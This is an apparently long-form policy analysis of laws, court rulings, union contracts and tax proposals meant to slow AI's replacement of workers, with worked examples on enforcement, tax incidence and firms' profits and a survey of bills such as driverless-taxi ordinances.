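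The clause about duties prohibits much more than the clause about displacement. Suppose AI could take over sorting applications from ten clerks in a county benefits office. If the county kept all ten on full pay and had them interview applicants instead, it would displace nobody, but it would still have transferred an existing duty to AI. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that this clause prevents almost any productivity gain from AI and rules out gradual automation as people retire.

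That is probably too strong. The law applies only to systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public, and it excludes basic automation. It also covers only existing duties. The original version, signed in December 2024, included future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, but lawmakers deleted that part before it took effect. A county can therefore let AI run a new programme that no employee has ever handled. The Manhattan Institute's stronger objections are that the law leaves "displacement" undefined and that cautious managers may avoid even lawful uses of AI.

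A dispute in Nassau County shows how much the wording matters. In September 2025, the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a union, complained that the district attorney's office had automated the entry of case data, which reduced union members' overtime. The union relied on collective-bargaining law because the state's AI law did not yet cover counties. Now that it does, the union could use the law's clause about duties, but not the one about displacement, which covers only "non-overtime work".

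### Dismissals that need another reason

On 28 April 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in eastern China published a ruling in favour of a worker whose employer had replaced him with AI. The worker, whom the court identified only as Zhou, checked the accuracy of AI answers for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him. Zhou won at arbitration, in a district court and on appeal, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

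The company relied on a rule that lets Chinese employers end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. The court decided that adopting AI was not such a change, and that other work at a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that arbitrators and courts in a similar Beijing case reasoned that a major change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, so a company that chooses to adopt AI should expect to bear the risks.

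Zhou was awarded just over 260,000 yuan (roughly $38,000), according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. The company had offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, and press accounts don't explain how the two sums are related. In Guangzhou, a graphic designer who had already received 41,000 yuan in severance won another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

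The Hangzhou ruling does not ban replacing workers with AI, although The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) notes that it is specially designated as a model for later cases. A company can still agree with an employee that they will leave. According to Taylor Wessing, a separate article of China's Labour Contract Law also allows redundancies after "major technological innovation". The Hangzhou government's account gives relocation as a typical example of a major change, so a company that moved its offices might have a better legal ground for dismissing people than one that automated without moving.

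Workers in China can ask for their jobs back instead of compensation, according to Linklaters' *PRC Supreme People's Court sets new benchmarks*. Zhou asked for compensation, and the ruling made his dismissal more expensive but did not preserve his job.

### Machines that a union contract keeps out

Employers and unions can agree on a ban without a new law. USMX's *Master Contract* (2026) is an agreement between the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, and port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts. It runs from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2030 and covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

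The longshore contract bars automation and AI from clerical work, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. It also sets a baseline of one union worker per gantry crane, and that worker may operate the crane remotely only while overseeing the whole handling process. An employer that breaks the contract could have to pay $10,000 a day into a fund. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals, and USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) keeps the earlier terms in force except where it changes them.

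The longshore contract bans full automation but allows partial automation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, but that such a crane still needs less labour than a conventional one. The extra wage is in effect a tax on partial automation. The contract binds only the employers that signed it, so a port outside it could automate completely and compete for the same ships.

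### Limits on building AI

Some proposed bans would restrict AI before it reaches any employer. On 25 March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The bill's findings, summarised in a *Section by Section* (2026) guide, include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The laws that Congress would have to pass to end the moratorium include protections for workers, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

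A moratorium would slow displacement by making computing power scarcer and probably more expensive. But it wouldn't stop an insurer from replacing its claims staff with AI that runs in an existing data centre. It would also hold back medical research as much as automated call centres. Suppliers could also serve American customers from abroad, though the bill would make that harder by restricting exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

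The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a weaker connection to jobs. It would prohibit systems that, in Sanders and Casar's summary, "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across many kinds of task, as well as systems able to disempower humanity. The ban would cover a system that could do most office jobs but not one that could only process insurance claims, however many people it displaced. Neither bill has become law.

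### Present workers and future ones

A rule against dismissal protects current workers, while a reserved occupation keeps their jobs open to people after they leave. In the made-up occupation of 100,000 workers, 4% leave each year. If employers may not dismiss anyone but may use AI to replace those who leave, about 66,500 workers remain after ten years, and no young people have joined them. If the law reserves the occupation and employers need as much work done as before, they hire about 4,000 people a year and the number of workers stays at 100,000.

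A rule against dismissal therefore suits Gates's example of factory workers nearing retirement, because the protection ends when they retire. It does little for the young Americans whose employment has fallen behind in AI-exposed occupations. In China, nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find a job in June 2026, Michigan Public reports, and the court rulings don't require anyone to hire them. Like a layoff tax, a strict rule against dismissal could even discourage employers from hiring young people.

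Reserving an occupation for humans improves young people's chances of getting a job in it but doesn't guarantee them one. A clinic that can't use AI as a therapist may leave a vacancy open and let its waiting list grow, in which case the ban gives no one a job.

New York's law partly combines the two approaches. When a clerk retires, the county still can't give AI the duties that the remaining clerks perform. But it doesn't have to replace the retired clerk, and once the last clerk has left, it could argue that no employee "currently" performs those duties.

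### Ways round a ban

Employers have five obvious ways to avoid these rules. The table applies them to four of the texts. Several entries are based on a plain reading of the wording, because courts have not yet ruled on those points.

| Way round | Illinois therapy law | New York public-employee law | Chinese dismissal rulings | East Coast dock contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave vacancies unfilled | Possible, but AI may not provide the therapy | Possible, but AI may not take duties that other staff perform | Possible | Limited by the baseline of one worker per crane |
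| Start a firm that never hires anyone | Blocked | Possible, since private firms are exempt | Possible | Possible outside the contract |
| Use a contractor that automates | Blocked | Unclear | Possible once staff have left lawfully | Blocked for some repair work |
| Move the work abroad | Unlawful for Illinois clients, but hard to police | Possible if people do the work there | Possible once staff have left lawfully | Ships can use ports outside the contract |
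| Keep a human in name only | Possible for treatment plans | Possible on a narrow reading | No need to | Limited, since the worker must oversee the whole process |

Contractors are a problem mainly for laws that protect an employer's own staff. Suppose a New York county waits for its mailroom staff to retire, then pays a company that sorts the mail with AI. The law doesn't mention contractors, so a union could argue that AI had taken over the employees' duties, and the county could reply that it had transferred them to a company. Lawmakers could settle this by covering all work done for the employer, whoever does it. The dock contract has a similar clause for chassis, the trailers that carry containers. Union members keep the repair work even if a shipping company sells the chassis to a business outside the agreement.

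It is harder to stop employers from keeping a human in name only. Illinois lets AI generate a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. If writing a plan takes an hour and approving one takes three minutes, a therapist can approve 20 plans in the hour it used to take to write one. Therapists would still keep most of their work, because the law also requires a person to conduct the sessions. In a job that was all paperwork, the same rule could preserve one post in 20.

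A law can prevent this by limiting how many cases one person may approve, much as the dock contract sets a number of workers per crane. Human-presence requirements for driverless vehicles involve a similar choice about how many vehicles one operator may supervise. Such a limit preserves jobs even when the human doesn't improve the work, so it is easier to defend where the checking matters.

### What AI may still do

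Almost every ban has to allow some use of AI, because a complete prohibition would cover ordinary office software. California's original bill would have barred schools and colleges from requiring staff to use educational technology. The Senate committee's analysis describes concerns about attendance systems, grading platforms and support for children with special needs. Lawmakers dropped the restrictions and kept only the definition of an employee.

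Illinois's therapy law instead lists what AI may and may not do. A therapist can use it to schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes, but needs a client's written consent before using it on a recorded session. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions about treatment or detect emotions. An inspector can check most of these rules without deciding whether AI "replaced" anyone. But lawmakers would need a different list for each occupation and have to revise each one as the work changed.

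### Who has to prove what, and who can sue

Workers often can't know why they lost their jobs. Zhou's employer cited restructuring, and Sixth Tone reports that he learned only during arbitration that the real reason was AI. A law that required workers to prove that AI was the cause would therefore fail to protect many of them.

The Chinese cases show a way to avoid this problem. An employer that relies on a major change has to prove it, so it gains little by citing a vague reorganisation to hide its use of AI. In the Beijing case, the employer also lost because it couldn't show that it had tried to agree on a new contract with the employee. New York's law doesn't state who has to prove the cause, and a county could blame a lost post on its budget. Reserving an occupation avoids the question of cause. To enforce the therapy law, the regulator only has to establish whether a licensed person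 conducted the session.

Who can bring a case matters as much as the burden of proof. In Illinois, the regulator investigates and receives the fines, and the act gives a replaced therapist no right to compensation. In New York, unions can take complaints to the state's Public Employment Relations Board. The dockworkers' union can request an audit of technology that a port has already installed. California's law has no enforcement provision.

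Chinese workers bring their own claims, first to arbitration and then to court. Zhou's lawyer told The New York Times that people have become far more willing to do so since the ruling. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Workers may also hesitate to sue an employer whose reference they need. Giving both workers and a regulator the right to act would help, since workers know what happened and the regulator can demand the company's records.

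### When a fine costs less than a wage

A fine deters an employer only if it exceeds the saving from breaking the law. Suppose an Illinois clinic pays a therapist $70,000 a year to see 40 clients for 24 sessions each. An illegal chatbot could replace the therapist for $5,000, saving $65,000. The regulator can fine the clinic up to $10,000 per violation, but the act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The last two columns assume that the clinic has a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year and pays the maximum fine if it is.

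| What counts as one violation | Fine if caught | Average fine per year | Clinic's average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the chatbot for a year | $10,000 | $1,000 | Gains $64,000 |
| Each client | $400,000 | $40,000 | Gains $25,000 |
| Each session | $9.6 million | $960,000 | Loses $895,000 |

If running the chatbot counts as a single violation, the clinic saves $55,000 even when the regulator is certain to catch it. Counting each client as a violation would deter the clinic only if the chance of being caught were above about 16%. Counting each session would deter it even if the regulator rarely caught anyone. The example leaves out lawsuits from clients and damage to the clinic's reputation, which could matter more than the fine. The regulator could also set the fine below the maximum, because the act ties the amount to the degree of harm.

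The dock contract's charge of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, far more than an employer could save by replacing one clerk. But if each clerk cost $150,000 a year, a terminal that replaced 25 of them would save $3.75 million, enough to cover the charge before counting the cost of the machines. A charge for each worker replaced would avoid this problem because it would rise with the number replaced.

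One-off compensation is weaker still. The 260,000 yuan that Zhou won equals a little over ten months of his salary, so his employer would recover it within a year if the AI cost little. To keep people like Zhou in work, a court would have to order employers to take them back, or a regulator would have to keep fining employers until they did.

### Whether these rules have preserved jobs

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has preserved jobs. California's has not taken effect. In New York, protection began in July 2025 for state employees and in December 2025 for local ones, according to CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence*. The Manhattan Institute searched court and labour-board decisions and found no formal disputes under the law, though it warns that complaints often stay private until someone decides them. An absence of disputes could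 mean employers are obeying the law, or that few wanted to replace anyone.

The same problem affects any simple count of teachers or therapists. If their numbers hold steady, that may be because AI wasn't about to replace them. A better test would compare Illinois therapists with those in similar states that have no such law, but the act has been in force only since August 2025.

The dock contract comes closest to a measurable gain. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36. The employers promised one extra job per crane, which would make 152 jobs at that port. This is not a count of people hired, and the cranes still reduce the total amount of labour.

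Evidence from ports without such a contract is disputed. In a video, a union claimed that automation at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs, S&P Global reports. The shipping company Maersk responded with employers' figures showing growth in the number of dockworkers there. Those figures count anyone paid for at least one hour, so they could rise even if total work fell.

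## What each policy does to the firms that gain

Some firms would earn more under a ban than under a tax, even though a tax takes only part of the saving from automation and a ban eliminates all of it. A few might earn more under either policy than they do now. A policy's effect on a firm depends on whether the firm uses AI, sells it or competes with firms that use it.

### Firms that have already automated

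In this example, an insurer has replaced a claims handler, who was paid $50,000 a year and served 1,000 customers, with $5,000 worth of AI. The insurer spent $60,000 adapting its systems, which will last five years. This table excludes interest and is based on the assumption that the AI supplier passes on the whole tax.

| Policy | Insurer's yearly saving | Saving over the system's five years | Yearly cost of the work per customer, without the system |
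|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | $225,000 | $5 |
| 10% token tax | $44,500 | $222,500 | $5.50 |
| 300% token tax | $30,000 | $150,000 | $20 |
| Ban | None | None | $50 |

The insurer easily recovers its investment even under the 300% tax. A ban makes the system worthless, and the insurer also has to recruit and train a new claims handler.

Since the insurer can't get its $60,000 back, it would take a higher tax to make it stop using AI than to deter a competitor from starting. A tax of just over $33,000 a year would stop a competitor from automating the same job, because the remaining saving would no longer cover the cost of a new system. The insurer would keep using AI until the tax reached $45,000. A tax between those amounts protects the insurer from competitors that want to copy it.

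A ban that exempted existing systems would protect early adopters even more. The insurer would keep its full $45,000 a year, and the law would stop its competitors from installing similar systems. Lawmakers might add such an exemption to avoid forcing firms to scrap equipment, but it would reward the firms that had displaced workers fastest.

### AI suppliers and the incidence of a token tax

*Incidence* means who bears the cost of a tax or rule after prices, wages and profits have adjusted, which can differ from who hands over the money. Ramzanali sorts AI taxes by who pays them, listing employers for a robot tax, and AI companies and their business customers for a token tax. But an AI company that owes a token tax can raise its prices, and its customers can respond by buying less.

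The split depends on how easily each side can walk away. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which suppliers cut what they offer when the price they receive falls by 1%. For a small tax:

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The table applies this to a 10% tax on the insurer's $5,000 of AI, with invented elasticities.

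| Who can switch more easily | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Buyer pays | Supplier absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 1 | 4 | $400 | $100 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | $250 | $250 |
| Buyers | 4 | 1 | $100 | $400 |

The last row probably describes the first months of a tax better than the later years. A supplier that has already trained a model and built a data centre would rather accept a lower price than leave its computers idle. Over time it can build fewer data centres, and more of the tax then reaches buyers. A token tax might therefore at first cut suppliers' profits and only later give employers much reason to keep workers.

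Buyers can also avoid the tax without hiring anyone. If the insurer can switch to an open-weight model that escapes the tax, the taxed supplier either loses the sale or absorbs most of the tax to keep it, and the claims handler is still out of work.

A ban affects suppliers more unevenly than a tax does. A company that sells only therapy chatbots loses its whole market in Illinois, along with whatever it spent developing a product for that state. A company that sells a general-purpose model loses only one of the model's many uses and can sell the same computing power to someone else. Under a token tax, both companies pay in proportion to their sales.

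Who bears a tax also matters for Gates's complaint that payroll tax encourages employers to use machines instead of workers. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel (2026) replies that economists generally expect workers to bear the employer's payroll tax through lower pay. On that view, an employer that now pays a $50,000 salary and $3,825 in tax would pay a $53,825 salary if there were no tax, so the tax doesn't increase what the employer saves by replacing the worker with a machine. This is plausible over many years, but less so for a worker whose pay cannot fall because of a contract or a minimum wage.

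### Competitors that still rely on people

A firm that employs people at $20 an hour struggles to compete with one whose robots cost $10 an hour. A $2 tax raises the competitor's cost to $12, still well below $20. Under a ban, both pay $20. Firms that have no plans to automate therefore gain little from a modest tax and a lot from a ban. Firms that were planning to automate next year can still do so under a tax but not under a ban.

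Small firms may be in the second group. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that large technology companies can absorb a tax on AI use, while small businesses and start-ups often cannot, even though they most need to become more productive. A percentage tax takes the same share of every firm's AI bill, but a shop with thin margins may drop a useful tool over a tax that a bank would hardly notice. The tax-free allowance for each employee would spare many such shops but would do little for a start-up with almost no employees. A ban could stop that start-up from opening at all.

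### Customers

How much customers lose depends on whether automation had lowered their prices. If many insurers compete and all of them use AI, the price of handling a customer's claims falls towards $5, plus a share of the cost of the system. A tax then raises every insurer's costs, so they can all pass it on to customers. A ban brings back the $50 cost. If there are only a few insurers and they never cut their prices, the tax comes mostly out of their profits. An insurer whose competitors still employ people to handle claims can't pass the tax on either, because those competitors' costs haven't changed.

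Customers may also pay the same tax more than once. Michel points out that AI is an input to other firms' products, so a tax on it builds up along the chain of production. A bank would pay the tax on its own AI, then pay it again through a higher price for software that another company wrote with AI.

Reserved occupations could raise prices, much as occupational licensing does. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cites research finding that licensing requirements in US states reduce employment and raise prices without matching benefits. The comparison is weaker for employment than for prices, because reserving an occupation excludes machines rather than workers. Employment could still fall if higher prices led customers to buy less.

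### Profits in the lost-customers example

In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms that automate can gain from a tax on automation. The table shows profit per task, including tasks that people still do, compared with no automation. It uses the earlier example of a $20 wage and AI that costs $6 a task. The figures are new calculations from the model's profit formula.

| Policy | Firms' profit, as a share of the wage | Firms' profit | AI suppliers' sales | Firms' profit if displaced workers recover all their income |
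|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 tax, with the revenue returned to firms | +0.061 | +$1.23 | $2.10 | +$4.00 |
| No policy | +0.016 | +$0.33 | $3.90 | +$4.90 |
| Total ban | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $6 tax, with the revenue kept by the state | −0.044 | −$0.88 | $2.10 | +$1.60 |

With no policy, firms automate 65% of their tasks. Averaged over all tasks, they save $9.10, but they lose $4.55 in sales and spend about $4.22 on adapting AI, which leaves them 33 cents. With the tax, they automate 35%. They then save $4.90, lose $2.45 in sales and spend about $1.22 on adaptation, which leaves them $1.23 before they pay the tax.

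The tax is $2.10 per task. If the state keeps it, firms are 88 cents worse off than if nobody had automated anything. They automate anyway, because no firm gains by holding back alone. A total ban stops them all at once, so they earn more under a ban than under a tax the state keeps.

For the tax to work, the state has to return the same amount to each firm however much that firm automates, because a firm that got its own payments back would ignore the tax. Firms do as well as under a ban if they get back about 42% of the revenue, and as well as with no policy if they get back about 57%.

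Giving the money to displaced workers also helps firms. If each displaced worker received the $6 and spent half of it on the firms' product, firms would make about 11 cents per task, less than with no policy but more than under a ban. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) similarly finds, in a different model, that how a government returns the revenue changes who gains and loses but has little effect on how much firms automate. A tax high enough to stop all automation raises no revenue.

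These results depend on competition making firms automate against their joint interest, as it does in the model. The last column shows the case where displaced workers recover all their income, which removes that problem. No policy is then best for firms and a ban is worst. Executives who expect AI to create plenty of good jobs therefore have no reason to welcome either policy, and nobody has yet shown that lost customers are reducing profits.

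AI suppliers have no such reason to want restraint, because their sales fall by 46% under the tax, whoever gets the revenue, and to zero under the ban. The adopting firms' gain of $1.23 might not last. In a version of the model where new firms can enter, higher profits attract them until the extra profit is gone.

### Why some firms prefer limits

In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to explain why governments so often regulate polluters directly when most economists recommend taxes. According to a published comment by Yohe, their answer is that the firms facing regulation prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

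Suppose ten brickworks each sell 100 loads of bricks at $10 a load, which just covers their costs. The government wants to cut the total from 1,000 loads to 800, and customers would pay $12 a load for that smaller amount. With a $2 tax, customers pay $12, the brickworks keep $10, and some may close because they are selling less. If the government instead limits each one to 80 loads, customers still pay $12, but the brickworks keep the extra $2 a load, so each earns an additional $160. New brickworks would normally open to share in that profit, but they can't sell bricks without a quota.

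The pollution and the price are the same in both cases, and the only difference is who gets the $1,600. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) makes the more general point that eight types of policy, including taxes, permits and regulations, can be equally efficient and still make different people richer or poorer. *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (Main and Baird, 1976), a comment on Buchanan and Tullock's paper of the same main title, identifies a mistake in the original. The mistake is in a separate example with two consumers, so it doesn't undermine the argument about an industry's profits.

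Buchanan and Tullock's argument fits a moratorium on new data centres well. Companies that already own data centres could charge more for computing power, and no newcomer could build a competing data centre. The argument also fits a cap on automation if the government gives existing firms the permits for free. A start-up would then have to buy permits from the companies it wanted to compete with.

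It fits a ban on AI in a particular occupation less well. Such a ban restricts how firms do the work but doesn't limit how much they do. If a state bans AI therapists, clinics no longer compete with chatbots, but anyone with qualified staff can still open a clinic, and that competition keeps profits down. If qualified therapists are scarce, most of the benefit may go to them as higher pay.

It fits AI suppliers worst of all. The brickworks can still sell 80 loads each, at a higher price, but an AI supplier banned from therapy can sell nothing there. A supplier should therefore prefer almost any tax to a ban on its main product.

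Strict rules can still help one supplier against another. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful AI models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". A fixed testing cost is harder for a small company to bear than for a large one. But the proposal would spare many small developers, because it covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It also concerns safety rather than jobs.

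### What the AI companies want

Jensen Huang opposes Gates's tax because he disagrees with Gates about jobs. He told Fox Business that companies that become more productive "don't lay off people, they hire more people" (Pringle, 2026, *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, though he accepts that it will disrupt many. He said he was in favour of taxes in general, and he is comfortable with higher taxes on the very rich.

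In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, Huang's forecast would justify a subsidy for automation if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs. His company, Nvidia, also has a lot to lose from a tax that reduced the use of AI, because such a tax, unlike a tax on billionaires, would reduce demand for its chips.

Anthropic has been more open to taxing its own product, but mostly as a later step. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists taxes on computing power and tokens among ideas for moderate disruption, which the company thought deserved serious study "even though they would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability". Its 2026 framework moves taxes on tokens, computing power or AI revenue to the most severe of three scenarios, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Even for that scenario, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

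Under the framework, Anthropic would also back rules and incentives for individual firms to "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt, with unemployment at about 10%. Anthropic does not say whether these would include taxes, caps or bans, but it insists that they apply to every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". The lost-customers model rests on similar reasoning. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, far below the level at which Anthropic would back these measures.

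In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei would start with tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and would readily accept some inefficiency to slow job losses. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes. In January he had given wealthy people a practical reason to support a tax, warning that if they don't back a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026).

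OpenAI proposes taxing mainly profits and investors. In its April 2026 paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), it suggests higher taxes on corporate income, on the largest capital gains and possibly on "sustained AI-driven returns". It also mentions exploring "taxes related to automated labor", but gives too little detail to show whether they might slow the replacement of workers. OpenAI says the taxes are needed because AI could erode the tax base that funds programmes such as Social Security and Medicaid, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026).

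A tax on profits is the easiest of these policies for an AI company to accept. The company owes nothing until it makes a profit, and its customers have the same reason to replace workers as before. A token tax reduces sales from the first day. An AI company's support for "taxing AI" is therefore weak evidence that it would accept slower automation.

### Productivity, investment and foreign competition

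ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a tax on computing power would hold back productivity growth when the United States badly needs it. The Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, while in the 1960s it often grew by more than 3%. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the think tank Reason Foundation, adds that such a tax would raise the cost of AI for medical research, translation and engineering. It quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

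The size of this loss depends on how much AI use the policy prevents. Suppose AI would raise productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.4% a year. After ten years, a tax that removed a tenth of the increase would leave output per hour about 1% lower than it would have been without the tax. A ban that removed half of the increase would leave it almost 5% lower. A modest tax mainly stops automation that is barely profitable, so it may reduce output even less than its effect on AI use suggests. A ban also stops the most valuable uses.

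Michel also warns that workers would pay for a tax on AI equipment, because lower investment leads to slower productivity growth and lower wages. He argues that the tax base is too small and shrinks too easily to raise much money, citing a forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in one year. Even a 100% tax on that spending would not cover the federal deficit. This is a good argument against relying on the tax for revenue, but a weaker one against using it to slow automation, since a base that shrinks quickly means that firms are using less AI. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* says the two objectives "pull in opposite directions".

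Critics and supporters also disagree about whether there is a harm to correct. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* treats lost jobs like pollution, so a correctly set tax should lower output and raise prices. The platform would reduce the tax if fears about jobs proved exaggerated. ITIF thinks those fears are exaggerated, because at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation.

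But 8% of US jobs is nearly 13 million. Losing them over 20 years would add about 3% to the ordinary number of layoffs, while losing them over two years would add about a third. ITIF's figure is reassuring only if the change is slow, but ITIF would rather help workers through the change with training and better unemployment insurance than slow it down.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, would instead cut taxes on pay, tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them, and end subsidies such as energy credits for projects that power data centres. Brookings has published a similar proposal, which addresses the worry about investment by taxing only consumers' use of AI, though this would not slow displacement.

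ITIF argues that a US tax would move investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. A tax based on where the customer is gives AI companies less reason to move, but American firms would still be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors whose AI is untaxed. A call centre in Ohio could lose its contracts to an automated one abroad, and it would lose them sooner under a ban. A nursing home faces no such competition, so the government could slow automation there without sending the work overseas.

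## Getting a tax or a ban adopted

As of December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a tax meant to slow AI's replacement of workers. Several US states have enacted bans, but each covers only one occupation or one group of employers. Governors and a mayor have vetoed most of the broader bans that reached them.

### Bills, vetoes and laws in force

Nobody had formally introduced an AI tax in Congress by mid-May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Casar introduced his token tax in August, and it has not become law. Other proposals lacked the detail a bill needs. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, wanted to charge "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data but didn't say what fraction. Senator Mark Kelly wanted AI companies to pay into a fund for workers, but wouldn't commit to calling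 the payment a tax.

Some state lawmakers have tried to tax employers directly. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, which covers bills up to early August 2026, describes a New York proposal to tax employers that displace workers with AI. A Mississippi bill would have charged employers with more than 50 employees up to $10,000 for each job lost. Neither bill advanced far. The Mississippi charge would have been mild, since an employer that saves $45,000 a year by replacing a worker would recover the full $10,000 in less than three months.

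The closest thing to an automation tax is in San Mateo County, California, where supervisors voted 4–0 in September 2026 for a system of robot permits, though final adoption was still pending that month. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), a business whose robots displace workers would have to move them to jobs with at least equal pay, give them 60 days' notice and severance, or pay a "County Automation Impact Fee" towards retraining. The ordinance covers only battery-powered robots, so it would not apply to an insurer that replaced its claims staff with software.

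The European Parliament took up the idea much earlier. In 2017, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, suggested that lawmakers consider a robot tax to support and retrain displaced workers. Parliament adopted her report on legal rules for robots by 396 votes to 123, but left out the tax. The report was not binding, so members rejected even a request for a tax. The academic Xavier Oberson, who proposed a robot tax at about the same time, met "intense" negative reactions, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

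States have been more willing to adopt narrow bans. Laws in Illinois, New York and California protect therapists, teachers and public employees, and Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) reports that Oregon has restricted replacing nurses. Government already licensed or employed these workers, so it had a say in who could do the job. A ban on AI claims handlers could not build on existing licensing or employment rules in this way.

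| Stage reached | Taxes and charges on displacement | Bans and limits |
|---|---|---|
| In force | None known | Therapists and community college teachers (Illinois), nurses (Oregon), public employees (New York) |
| Enacted, not yet in effect | None known | School staff (California) |
| Approved in an initial vote | Robot permits with an optional fee (San Mateo County) | None known |
| Vetoed | None known | Driverless trucks (California, Colorado), port automation (California), driverless taxis (Minneapolis) |
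| Introduced | Token tax (Congress), charges for displaced workers (New York, Mississippi) | Data-centre moratorium (Congress), driverless taxis (Boston) |

Many lawmakers want more evidence before they choose either policy. Connecticut enacted a law requiring a study of AI's effect on its workforce, and New York began asking employers whether automation had caused their mass layoffs. A state spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that no New York employer had said yes by October 2025. Lawmakers may not get this evidence soon if they rely on employers to volunteer it.

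### The campaign against driverless taxis

Driverless vehicles are the clearest case of people seeking a ban to protect jobs, because many supporters openly give that reason. The supporters' main opponent is Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles by September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025.

The Boston City Council questioned Waymo for four hours on 24 July 2025. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* quotes Councillor Enrique Pepén, whose main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods of so many people". The next day, Councillor Erin Murphy announced legislation to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle.

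A proposed Boston ordinance would keep driverless cars off the city's streets until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' jobs. After that, every car would still need an operator, whatever the study found. A Waymo spokesperson said Boston would be the first major city to ban the technology "based entirely on vibes". Claims Journal reported in October 2025 that the sponsors included both progressive and moderate councillors, but the committee's chair thought the text needed more work before a vote.

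In September 2026, four Minneapolis council members proposed requiring each driverless taxi to carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage and seated within reach of the steering and brakes. Waymo called this a "de facto ban" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*).

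Supporters said the ordinance would protect thousands of ride-share jobs. Frey called it a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety" instead. On 15 October, the council voted 7–5 to override him, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*, but an override needed nine votes. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) adds that supporters plan to try again and that neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study.

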